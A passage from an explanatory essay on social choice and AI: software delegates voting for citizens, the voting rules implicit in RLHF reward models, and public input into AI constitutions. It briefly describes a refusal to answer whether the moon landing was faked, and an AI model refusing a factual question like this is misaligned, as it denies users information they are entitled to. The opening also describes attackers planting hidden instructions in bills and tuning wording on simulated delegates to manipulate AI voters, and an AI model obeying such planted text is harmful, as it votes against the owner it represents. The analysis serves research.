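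These attackers controlled one opinion in a group of about five. The author of a bill would have more power, because every delegate would read the bill. Opponents could search the public text for hidden instructions, but they would find it harder to object to innocent-looking wording that the author had tested on thousands of simulated delegates and chosen because it won the most votes.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software vote for small investors at company meetings, partly to test the idea for politics. The paper describes such representatives as "incorruptible". Gudiño-Rosero's results suggest that other people can make software act against its owner's interests, even though it gains nothing from a bribe.

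### Consent, control and the right to override

Hidalgo answers many objections by saying that his experiments would be voluntary and non-binding. People could withdraw their data at any time, and parliament could ignore the results. This is a good answer for an experiment, but a city that governed through delegates would find it hard to keep to those terms. When the investment company Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2 per cent of those eligible took part.

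If residents signed up at that rate, officials would be tempted to predict the other 98 per cent from their profiles. Software would then cast votes in those people's names without their authorisation. The accuracy figures from Brazil and the United States would not show how well these predictions worked, because they come from people who did choose or vote.

Proponents also point out that a citizen could correct her delegate's vote before the count, or switch to another algorithm if the delegate kept making mistakes. But checking its votes takes the attention that the delegate was supposed to save. If it casts 100 votes a year and gets 30 wrong, she has to read all 100 proposals to find the mistakes. The delegate could consult her only when it was uncertain, but a model that gives the same wrong answer five times shows little sign of uncertainty. Nor can it explain its votes as a politician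 can. Gudiño and colleagues concede that researchers don't fully understand why a model chooses one proposal over another, whereas voters can question elected politicians and vote them out.

A delegate trained on last year's answers will also keep voting according to last year's opinions. Hidalgo raises the possibility of giving stated preferences an expiry date. This seems sensible, because a delegate that abstained until its owner renewed her expired answers would miss some votes but wouldn't cast ones she no longer agreed with.

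People often change their minds when they argue with each other, and a system that only adds up predictions leaves this out. Hidalgo hopes predictions will start debates instead of replacing them. For example, a newspaper could publish how a "congress of avatars" would vote on gun law, and readers might take more interest in the real bill. He also argues that compromise would survive, because a bill with 30 per cent in favour, 25 per cent against and 45 per cent abstaining would have to be rewritten until it gained enough support.

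In their work on shareholders, Fulay and colleagues worry that people who hand every decision to software will lose interest and eventually become less able to judge for themselves. They suggest that software might complement assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen investors, who would discuss the issues in person. Neither side offers trial evidence on whether software delegates make people more or less engaged.

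Finally, whoever controls the models could control the votes. Instead of a central platform, Hidalgo would use a system more like email, in which people store their data with a provider of their choice and pick a prediction algorithm from an open market. This would stop one company from holding everyone's data, but it wouldn't make the delegates' errors independent. Many algorithms could rely on the same few language models, and even models from different companies can share a bias. Claude and Llama both predicted too few Democratic votes among men in all three elections.

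The city could look for a shared bias by asking a random sample of residents to vote on the same measure themselves. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three points, too wide to reveal a two-point bias. With 10,000 the margin falls to about one point, but the city would then have a good estimate of what residents wanted without using the delegates.

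## What voting rule do AI models trained on human feedback follow?

Most developers of language models pool many people's judgments into a single score, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whereas a software delegate predicts one person's votes. Suppose the city wants a chatbot that answers residents' questions about traffic policy, including which goal should come first in setting the traffic lights. The chatbot can recommend short journeys (J), safety (S) or clean air (C), and the 100 citizens of the city's second electorate help train it. The training has three steps.

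1. People see a question with two possible answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they often build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that produces the number.
3. They train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before.

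The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(y) is the reward of answer *y*, the probability that someone prefers *y* to *z* is

P(y beats z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r(y) − r(z))</sup>).

Equal rewards imply an even split, and if the reward for *y* is higher by 1, *y* wins 73 per cent of the time. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula is the one used earlier for a voter who sometimes makes mistakes, but here it treats all the annotators (the people who compare the answers) as one such voter. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary voter a "mythical" user.

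### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

The fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda scores if the data are unlimited, developers compare every pair of answers equally often, and each answer can have any reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

If an answer wins more comparisons than its reward predicts, raising the reward would fit the data better. So in the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If we count each answer as tying with itself, every answer is compared with the same set of answers, so a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. The rewards therefore rank the answers by how often they win, as the Borda count does.

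In the second electorate, safety wins 54.5 per cent of its comparisons, short journeys 52 per cent and clean air 43.5 per cent. Safety therefore gets the highest reward, although 65 of the 100 citizens prefer short journeys to safety. Fitting the formula to these ballots gives the following predictions.

| Comparison | Citizens who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety against short journeys | 35% | 52% |
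| Safety against clean air | 74% | 57% |
| Short journeys against clean air | 39% | 56% |

The model matches the three averages exactly but picks the wrong winner in two of the three contests. The majorities form a cycle, which a single score for each option can't reproduce, so the model could get at most two contests right.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and report the common criticism that choosing it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. The first claim is too generous, because comparisons don't record how strongly anyone objects. Safety wins here because only 26 citizens put it last, but those 26 may object to it strongly.

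Training can make a chatbot almost always give the answer with the highest reward, even when that answer's lead is narrow. The fitted rewards are about 0.12 for safety, 0.05 for short journeys and −0.17 for clean air. In theory, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e<sup>k × reward</sup>, where *k* measures how hard the developers push towards high rewards. If the three answers were equally likely before training, the trained chatbot recommends safety 37 per cent of the time when *k* is 1 and about 97 per cent when *k* is 50.

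The same rewards can also act like a different voting rule, random dictatorship, in which a citizen drawn at random makes each decision. Suppose a system choosing between two options picks each with its predicted probability, instead of always taking the one with the higher reward. It would choose safety in 54.5 per cent of the contests involving safety, exactly as often as random dictatorship would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a system has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as random dictatorship if annotators never make mistakes and utilities are weighted sums of an option's features.

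Before fitting begins, many developers replace the split vote on each pair with the majority's choice and treat the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rewards then follow the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the second electorate, each aim wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same reward and training has no basis for changing the chatbot's answers. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that training methods can implement a voting rule even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

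### Near-identical answers

The Borda count is sensitive to clones, and language models produce many of them because they can word the same answer in different ways. Suppose the chatbot's developers add a second wording of the safety answer, and the citizens are evenly split on which wording they prefer.

| Answer | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 54.5% | 53% (each wording) |
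| Short journeys | 52% | 56.3% |
| Clean air | 43.5% | 37.7% |

Short journeys now get the highest reward because they can beat two versions of the same rival answer instead of one. This happens even though no citizen has changed her mind and the new answer adds no new content.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning has this weakness even when the copies are only approximate. They also trained neural networks to score answers to the request "Describe Paris". Answers about romance had the highest average score on the original data, but answers about art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The effect can therefore appear in trained networks, though a case study of one request can't show how often it changes a commercial chatbot.

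The proposed remedy gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The two safety wordings would then share roughly the weight that one had before, and safety would come first again. In the Paris test, the weighted rewards hardly changed when the duplicates were added. But somebody has to choose how to measure closeness, and a program may treat two answers as almost identical when they differ only by the word "not", even though a resident would take them to mean opposite things.

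### Reversing a unanimous preference

RLHF can rank an answer above one that everybody prefers to it, which the Borda count never does. This can happen because a real reward model computes rewards from an answer's features instead of setting each answer's reward separately, so changing one reward changes others too.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which score an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, they proved that the Bradley-Terry method and a wide family of similar methods can all produce rewards that reverse a unanimous preference. For each method, this happens with some set of answers and annotators, even if every annotator compares every pair.

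*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the problem with an example that needs only one annotator. In a version of the example adapted to the city, the annotator values a unit of quiet five times as much as a minute saved, and she compares three plans.

| Plan | Minutes saved | Units of quiet gained | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
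| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 4 |

She prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose we tightly limit the size of the model's weights. Plan A differs from the other two by about ten minutes, while C differs from B by only one minute and one unit of quiet. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the available weight on minutes, so the model assigns a high probability to her choosing A but ranks C below B. With several annotators, disagreement keeps the reward gaps small even without an explicit limit, because a large gap would fit one side's choices well and the other side's very badly.

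Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible models, including when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of any fixed width with limited weights. However, these proofs fix the model first and then construct a set of answers on which it fails. A developer who can enlarge the model after seeing the data has a better chance of avoiding the failure, and the theorems don't show how often large reward models fail on ordinary data. Halpern and colleagues add that developers often train the features along with the weights, whereas the linear theorem holds the features fixed.

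Perfect agreement among thousands of annotators is also rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more if the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One answer could easily be better than another on all three and still get a lower reward.

They show that linear models do respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers equally and all the differences are the same size. Developers could move towards this by choosing pairs more evenly and rescaling the differences, though no real dataset covers every direction. Ge and colleagues instead change the rule, ranking answers by the number of majority contests they win, as far as a linear model and the unanimous preferences allow. Unanimity has to be a separate requirement because, as they also prove, no linear rule based on majority results alone can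 always respect it.

### What comparisons can't reveal

Even a perfect fit to the comparisons may not show which answer does people the most good. Suppose 20 of the 100 citizens value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80 value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. If β, the reliability of their choices, is 5, each of the 20 chooses X over a rival 99 per cent of the time, and each of the 80 does so 38 per cent of the time. X and every other answer therefore each win almost exactly half their comparisons, even though X is worth 20 in total and each of the other answers only 8.

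Gölz and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove a limit on every method. If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data is enough to identify X. With many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion, or worst-case loss of welfare, below the bound given earlier for maximal lotteries, which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For large β, the Borda count's distortion can be about twice that bound.

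Asking each person more questions could identify the 20 people who keep choosing X. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that, under certain assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three answers instead of the better of two can reveal almost everything about a population's preferences. But the developer must also be willing to act on the answers. Some voting rules give an option that loses every majority contest at most an equal share of the probability. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to all of these rules, however many comparisons each person makes. The Borda count and maximal lotteries are among them, and with a slight change to the example, X would lose every majority contest.

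RLHF can do much worse when the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour. Suppose 97 citizens value an expert's answer at 1, answer A at 0.2 and answer B at 0, while the other three value only B, at 1. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the expert's answer and either A or B. A wins 3.2 per cent of its comparisons with the expert's answer and B wins 3.6 per cent, so B gets a higher reward, although A is worth 19.4 in total and B only 3. A would beat B in 71 per cent of direct comparisons, but the data contain few of them. If staying close to its original behaviour means the chatbot can hardly ever write like the expert, training pushes it towards B.

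Gölz and colleagues show that in cases like this, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β. If the choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other, the loss may have no limit. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models with the same formula and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that this schedule might affect the ranking, but they have not shown that it has put a bad model first.

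### Training without a single score

Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward model. Developers fit a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, then look for a way of answering that no alternative beats on average. In practice, they train the chatbot against versions of itself. For a single question, with no penalty for differing from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery. In the second electorate, the chatbot would therefore recommend short journeys about half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes this rule as a replacement for the Borda count.

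Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the smallest possible worst-case loss. This guarantee holds however developers choose the pairs and however close the chatbot must stay to its original behaviour, provided we compare the resulting chatbot only with others under the same restriction. This is a strong argument for Nash learning over RLHF, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of clones. Exact copies don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change it, no matter how similar they are.

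Two residents who ask the same question may also get opposite advice. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varied answers may be fairer on controversial questions, since any one answer leaves something out. They also suggest using a voting rule that picks several winners and listing them all in one reply. The list seems better than a lottery for a resident who wants to understand the dispute, because a lottery shows her only one answer.

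A guarantee for the whole population can still leave some groups badly served. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to every group on a list that developers draw up in advance, even if the groups overlap. The chatbot is given each user's group memberships and adjusts its answers to them. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mixture of coffees was worth 1.28 times as much as what Nash learning provided, and 1.08 times as much as what their method provided.

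Both figures are far from the worst cases in the theorems, which is somewhat reassuring, but people's tastes in coffee may be a poor guide to their views on immigration. The method also works by giving different people different answers, which isn't possible when a system has to make one decision for everyone, as a traffic light does.

Developers who keep the reward model can still change its voting rule. The fitting process minimises a loss, which measures how badly the rewards match the recorded choices, and the Bradley-Terry loss leads to the Borda count. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses whose best fits correspond to other classical voting rules. A developer could therefore choose a voting rule and then use the matching loss. These guarantees apply to the best fit for a whole population, so limited data or a restricted model could produce a different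 result.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately, with help from social choice theory, instead of inheriting one from a training method. In their example with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count puts C first by 25 points to B's 24, instant-runoff voting puts A first, and a rule that drops the narrowest majority in a cycle puts B first. A developer who used standard RLHF on these voters would favour C by a single point, and might never learn that other rules pick A or B.

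Conitzer and colleagues apply the same argument to the questions that annotators answer. Good feedback should be natural for people to give, informative about what they value, and usable in training. A free comment meets the first two requirements but is hard to train on. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be easy but would reveal nothing about their values. They suggest letting annotators choose among formats such as approvals, rankings, scores and written principles, though someone would then have to decide how to weigh one person's ranking against another's score.

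Publishing the rule would at least let outsiders test it for clones and reversed preferences. But it is doubtful whether the annotators are an electorate. The Bradley-Terry method, like Condorcet's jury theorem, makes sense if the annotators are all trying to detect the same fact, such as whether a computer program works. Ge and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when people disagree because they have different values. A developer who uses one method for both kinds of question treats a dissenting opinion on abortion as an error, as if it were a wrong judgment about code.

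Annotators also have no mandate from anyone. Researchers and companies have recruited them through crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, or through firms such as Scale AI. If the city replaced its 100 citizens with 100 contractors from another country, the mathematics would be the same, and the chatbot would recommend whatever the contractors ranked highest.

Conitzer and colleagues would start from everyone the system affects. If developers can't ask all of them, they could select a representative group the way organisers select citizens' assemblies, let people elect representatives to give feedback, or let people delegate the task to someone they trust. Each of these methods would give annotators a better claim to speak for others.

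## What happened when the public was asked to set an AI system's values?

Researchers have put such questions to the public since at least 2022, when Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a system to win votes on how to share money. Four players received unequal sums, and each decided how much to pay into a common fund. The fund grew, and a sharing scheme divided it among them. The system used simulated players to learn which schemes people would vote for. Real players then tried its scheme and a rival, and voted for one of them. The system's scheme won majorities against several standard ones. It partly made up for the unequal start, but gave little back to players who had kept most of their money.

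These voters knew what they were choosing because they had just played under both schemes. Someone who votes on a chatbot's principles has to guess how those principles will affect its answers. But the players had no say over the game or the schemes, and the winning scheme applied only within the experiment.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried something closer to a real decision. Anthropic already trained its Claude models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how 1,002 American adults produced an alternative. On an online platform called Polis, participants agreed with, disagreed with or passed on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After voting on 30, they could add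 statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper prints 34, which is the number of votes per statement.)

The participants supplied most of the statements and all of the votes. The organisers made the other choices.

| Stage | What the organisers decided |
|---|---|
| Sampling | They matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, and left out people with no familiarity with generative AI. |
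| Examples | They wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles. |
| Moderation | They cut 1,127 statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant. |
| Selection | They kept the statements with the widest agreement until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. |
| Rewording | They merged similar statements and turned each result into an instruction for training. |
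| Conflicts | They set no order of priority, so the model has to settle any clash between principles. |

Some of the moderation required judgment. The organisers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a change to the constitution couldn't give the model a way to report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot that only wrote replies. But a model that can send emails could follow the instruction, and people would disagree strongly about whether it should.

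Polis sorted participants by their voting patterns into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. To measure agreement on a statement, the organisers multiplied the share of the first group who agreed with it by the share of the second. A statement accepted by 99 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one would score 0.99 × 0.70, or about 0.69, which is below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement accepted by 86 per cent of each group would score 0.74 and be included, although fewer people support it overall.

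This protects a small group better than a simple count, since a statement that nobody in one group accepts scores zero. But the protection is the same whatever the group's size, so 50 people could block a statement as easily as 950. It also depends on how the software draws the groups, and a minority too scattered to form its own group gets no special protection.

Dong and colleagues, who studied how society might decide which options are acceptable, want officials to be able to name the voters or the better option that led to each exclusion. The scores meet this standard because they show which group withheld its support, but the moderation does not, because no voter rejected the statement about reporting crimes.

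Participants mostly agreed. On the typical statement, the gap between "agree" and "disagree" was about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that people have similar views on how chatbots should behave, but many of the statements were as general as "AI should be respectful". People who all want a chatbot to be honest and kind can still disagree about what it should tell someone who has written a bad poem.

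The rewording also changed the meaning of some statements. Many answers can meet the standard "AI should be respectful". The organisers changed it to "Choose the response that is most respectful", which favours the most respectful answer even if that answer follows another principle less well.

### What would count as success?

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

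The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge, and the standard model scored 72.4. On school mathematics, the public model scored 85.6 per cent and the standard model 85.2. Raters who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. These results suggest that the public's principles did not seriously harm the model's performance, but they can't show that the model follows those principles, because a model that didn't follow them might score just as well.

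The public model did show less social bias in all nine categories that the researchers tested. This is better evidence that the constitution had an effect, especially because the improvement was relatively large for disability, which the public's list covers more fully than Anthropic's does.

In a comparison with opinion polls, the public model's answers matched Americans' opinions less closely than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give political opinions. If so, it was probably doing what participants had asked for. People may want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are, so a model whose answers match the public's opinions doesn't necessarily behave as the public wants.

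The public model was more willing to answer questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the researchers wrote some of their prompts to bring out differences between the two constitutions, so examples like this can't show how consistently either model follows its constitution.

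Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of this. For a better test, the organisers could take questions on which the two constitutions conflict, show a new sample of Americans both models' unlabelled answers, and ask which they would want from a chatbot. They could also repeat the whole process with another 1,002 people and different moderators. If the resulting constitution differed greatly from the first public one, it would be hard to say that either represented the public.

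### Representing people who disagree

A rule that selects for broad agreement leaves out opinions held only by a minority, even a large one. In 2023 Sara Fish and colleagues proposed generative social choice, which produces a short slate of statements that represents views in proportion to how many participants hold them. Participants first give their opinions in their own words. A language model then predicts how strongly each person would agree with any statement, and writes new statements for groups who seem to share a view.

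Suppose the city wants four statements to represent 100 residents' views on traffic, so that each represents 25 people. The program looks for the statement that a group of 25 residents would endorse most strongly, adds it to the slate and sets those residents aside. It repeats this with the remaining 75, then 50, then 25. If any 25 residents would all strongly endorse the same statement, at least one of them ends up with a statement she endorses about as strongly. The single transferable vote gives solid coalitions similar protection, but here nobody has to fix the list of options in advance.

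The method takes power away from whoever would have written the ballot and gives some of it to the language model. Its guarantee holds only if the model predicts people's views correctly, and those predictions can go wrong in the same ways as a software delegate's. Like principles chosen by the single transferable vote, the statements on the slate may still conflict.

OpenAI has used public input to revise rules it had already written. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge AI answers to contested questions, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It changed some passages where the two differed and left others alone. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements justified a change. In January 2026 it released CoVal, a dataset from this work. Such releases let outsiders combine the same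 judgments under a different rule and see whether the result changes.

### Voting again as values change

Public opinion may change after a company has trained its model. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to work on AI had succeeded and given their system the values of their time. People today would find many of those values repressive, and a widely used system could have made them harder to change. Because retraining a large model is expensive, Freedman proposes updating a much smaller program that chooses among the model's answers.

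Freedman assumes that people judge answers by the same few qualities and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Finding those qualities takes a lot of data, but the developers do it only once. They can then estimate a new participant's weights from a few comparisons, and she cites research in which ten were enough. The participants' weights form a jury. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several answers, the software ranks them as each juror would, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees. The developers recruit new jurors and retire old ones from time to time, without changing the language model.

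Freedman simulated past voters because she couldn't test this on future ones. She invented jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries by deciding how much weight people in each period would typically give to six moral concerns, including care, equality and purity. Juries of 30 then chose among numbered answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The table shows the answer on gender equality that won most often in 200 random draws of each jury.

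| Jury | Plurality | Instant-runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteenth century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twentieth century | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Twenty-first century | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal mix of all three | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

When all the jurors came from one century, the voting rule did not change the result. The mixed jury chose the sixteenth century's favourite answer under two of the rules and the twentieth century's under the other two. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn, since the instant-runoff winner won in only 67 per cent of the mixed juries. Freedman set the jurors' values by hand, so the experiment shows how the method works but not whether it could follow a real change in morality.

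She also calculates how far a jury's values can lag behind the public's. Suppose public values shift by at most δ a year, and the jury draws equally from each of the last five years' recruits. The jurors' recorded values are zero to four years old, and two on average, so this delay alone can put the jury at most 2δ out of date. Keeping only the newest recruits would remove the lag, but the smaller jury would represent the public less accurately.

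This calculation covers only changes in the weights, because the list of qualities stays fixed. If the Dartmouth system couldn't register whether an answer respected disabled people, no later jury could have voted for answers that did. The jury also can't choose an answer that the language model never writes. Freedman sees a safety benefit in this, since a misbehaving model can propose answers but can't choose among them. But as the city's majority cycles showed, whoever controls the agenda can have a lot of power over the result.

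### How much authority changes hands?

A company can ask thousands of people for their views and then ignore them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, that measures how much decision-making power an organisation has handed over. The right-hand column shows the scale applied to the city.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
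|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The contractor chooses the priorities. |
| 1 | Advises, when the authority asks | Residents vote, and the contractor interprets the result. |
| 2 | Produces a finished decision, which the authority can change only by a procedure fixed in advance | The residents' list goes into the software unless the mayor vetoes it on published grounds. |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the remit | The list goes into the software. |
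| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition arises, and is binding | A rise in injuries triggers a new vote. |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Residents control the trigger and the voting rule. |

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI at about level 1. The public's list shaped a research model, and Anthropic used one clause from the list to train a released model. If the company had decided beforehand how it would edit and accept the list, the exercise might have reached level 2. With a commitment to adopt the result, it could have reached level 3.

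A high level doesn't guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums aim to represent the public, but they only advise. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether they have time to deliberate, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. They warn that a binding vote could commit the organisation to a bad decision if the process falls short on these points.

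The scale also applies only within a remit, which the organisation may set itself. A company could reach level 3 by promising to obey a vote on its chatbot's tone of voice. Even a binding vote doesn't oblige the company to do something infeasible, and infeasibility was roughly the moderators' reason for removing the statement about reporting crimes. Someone outside the company would need to be able to check a claim that something is infeasible.

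Written principles are only one part of an AI system that the public might decide. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies other decisions at every stage of development, including which data to collect, how to label it, what kind of model to build and what to train it to maximise. Collective Constitutional AI left all of these to the developers. The public may have little to say about a model's architecture, but the paper points out that architecture affects properties people care about, such as bias and environmental impact.

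### A council to choose constitutions

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving part of this decision to a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans. They would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public, rather than write their own. A submission from the public would need 100,000 signatures. Only models that followed one of the three constitutions would qualify for federal contracts, so companies could ignore the council if they were willing to give up those contracts.

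This would give the public much more authority than an advisory survey. But as in the city's vote on three principles, a bloc of 51 could take every place unless the council used a proportional rule such as the single transferable vote. Even then, each company would choose which of the three winners to follow. If they all chose the same one, the groups that had won places for the other two would gain nothing.

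Experts from government and industry would also influence the council by writing its training materials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would check submissions for missing parts and undue risks, and could recall the council and suggest amendments if AI advanced faster than expected. Citizens need expert help to compare constitutions, but a government that wanted a particular result could try to use the training materials to steer them towards it.

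Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests a council of this kind as a step from public input to public oversight. Rose, who worked on Meta's forums with Stanford University, proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts handle implementation. Collective Constitutional AI shows that values and implementation are hard to separate, since its organisers made value judgments even when they were only rewording statements.

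Rose also argues that public input rebuilds trust. His main example is Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 as officials introduced digital tools for consulting citizens. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the consultation.

### Should voters settle an AI system's design?

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He also told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) defends the view that it is fine that nobody elected Amodei.

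Ovadya and colleagues reply to the main arguments against direct public control. One is the libertarian argument that people should decide for themselves how to use AI. Ovadya and colleagues agree for most decisions, but not for those that affect third parties or that people can't easily opt out of. This distinction seems right, because residents can use different chatbots but have to share the same traffic lights.

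Another objection is that elected governments should regulate AI, so companies don't need to hold votes. Ovadya and colleagues answer that companies can act faster and know more about their systems, and that both the companies and the risks cross national borders. But public input to companies works better as a supplement to regulation than as a substitute, because a legislature answers to a whole electorate, while a company can choose whom it consults and stop consulting them at any time.

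Critics also fear that votes would slow development and help countries that don't hold them. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes needn't be slow if people invest in better ones. For the more ambitious proposals, this remains a hope. Frazier's council, for example, would normally choose constitutions once every two years, while companies release new models every few months.

In a February 2026 interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei suggested that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this yet because legislation is so slow. In November 2026, after a report that many people at Anthropic wanted humanity to surrender some decisions to AI, he denied holding that view and wrote that AI must answer to legitimate democratic processes. According to Business Today's *Should humans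 hand over decisions to AI?*, he also wrote that people should never sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency. That principle is hard to reconcile with delaying legislators' involvement because they are slow, though he could reply that rules already out of date when they pass wouldn't serve the public either.

Obsolete makes the opposite objection, that companies offer the public far too little. It calls their consultations little more than "market research" because the companies decide whether and how to use the results. It also objects that companies ask people how to adjust the technology but never whether to build it. Both criticisms apply to Collective Constitutional AI. Bachmann and colleagues likewise make authorising a system the first decision open to collective control. Obsolete predicts that people would vote against building artificial general intelligence if they could, though the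 result might depend on the question's wording.

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a September CBS News interview, Jo Ling Kent asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He said a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He was more open to oversight or "joint governance" by several democratically elected governments, but he didn't commit to handing anything over and expected the work to take years. In the meantime, Anthropic decides which of the public's principles its models learn.
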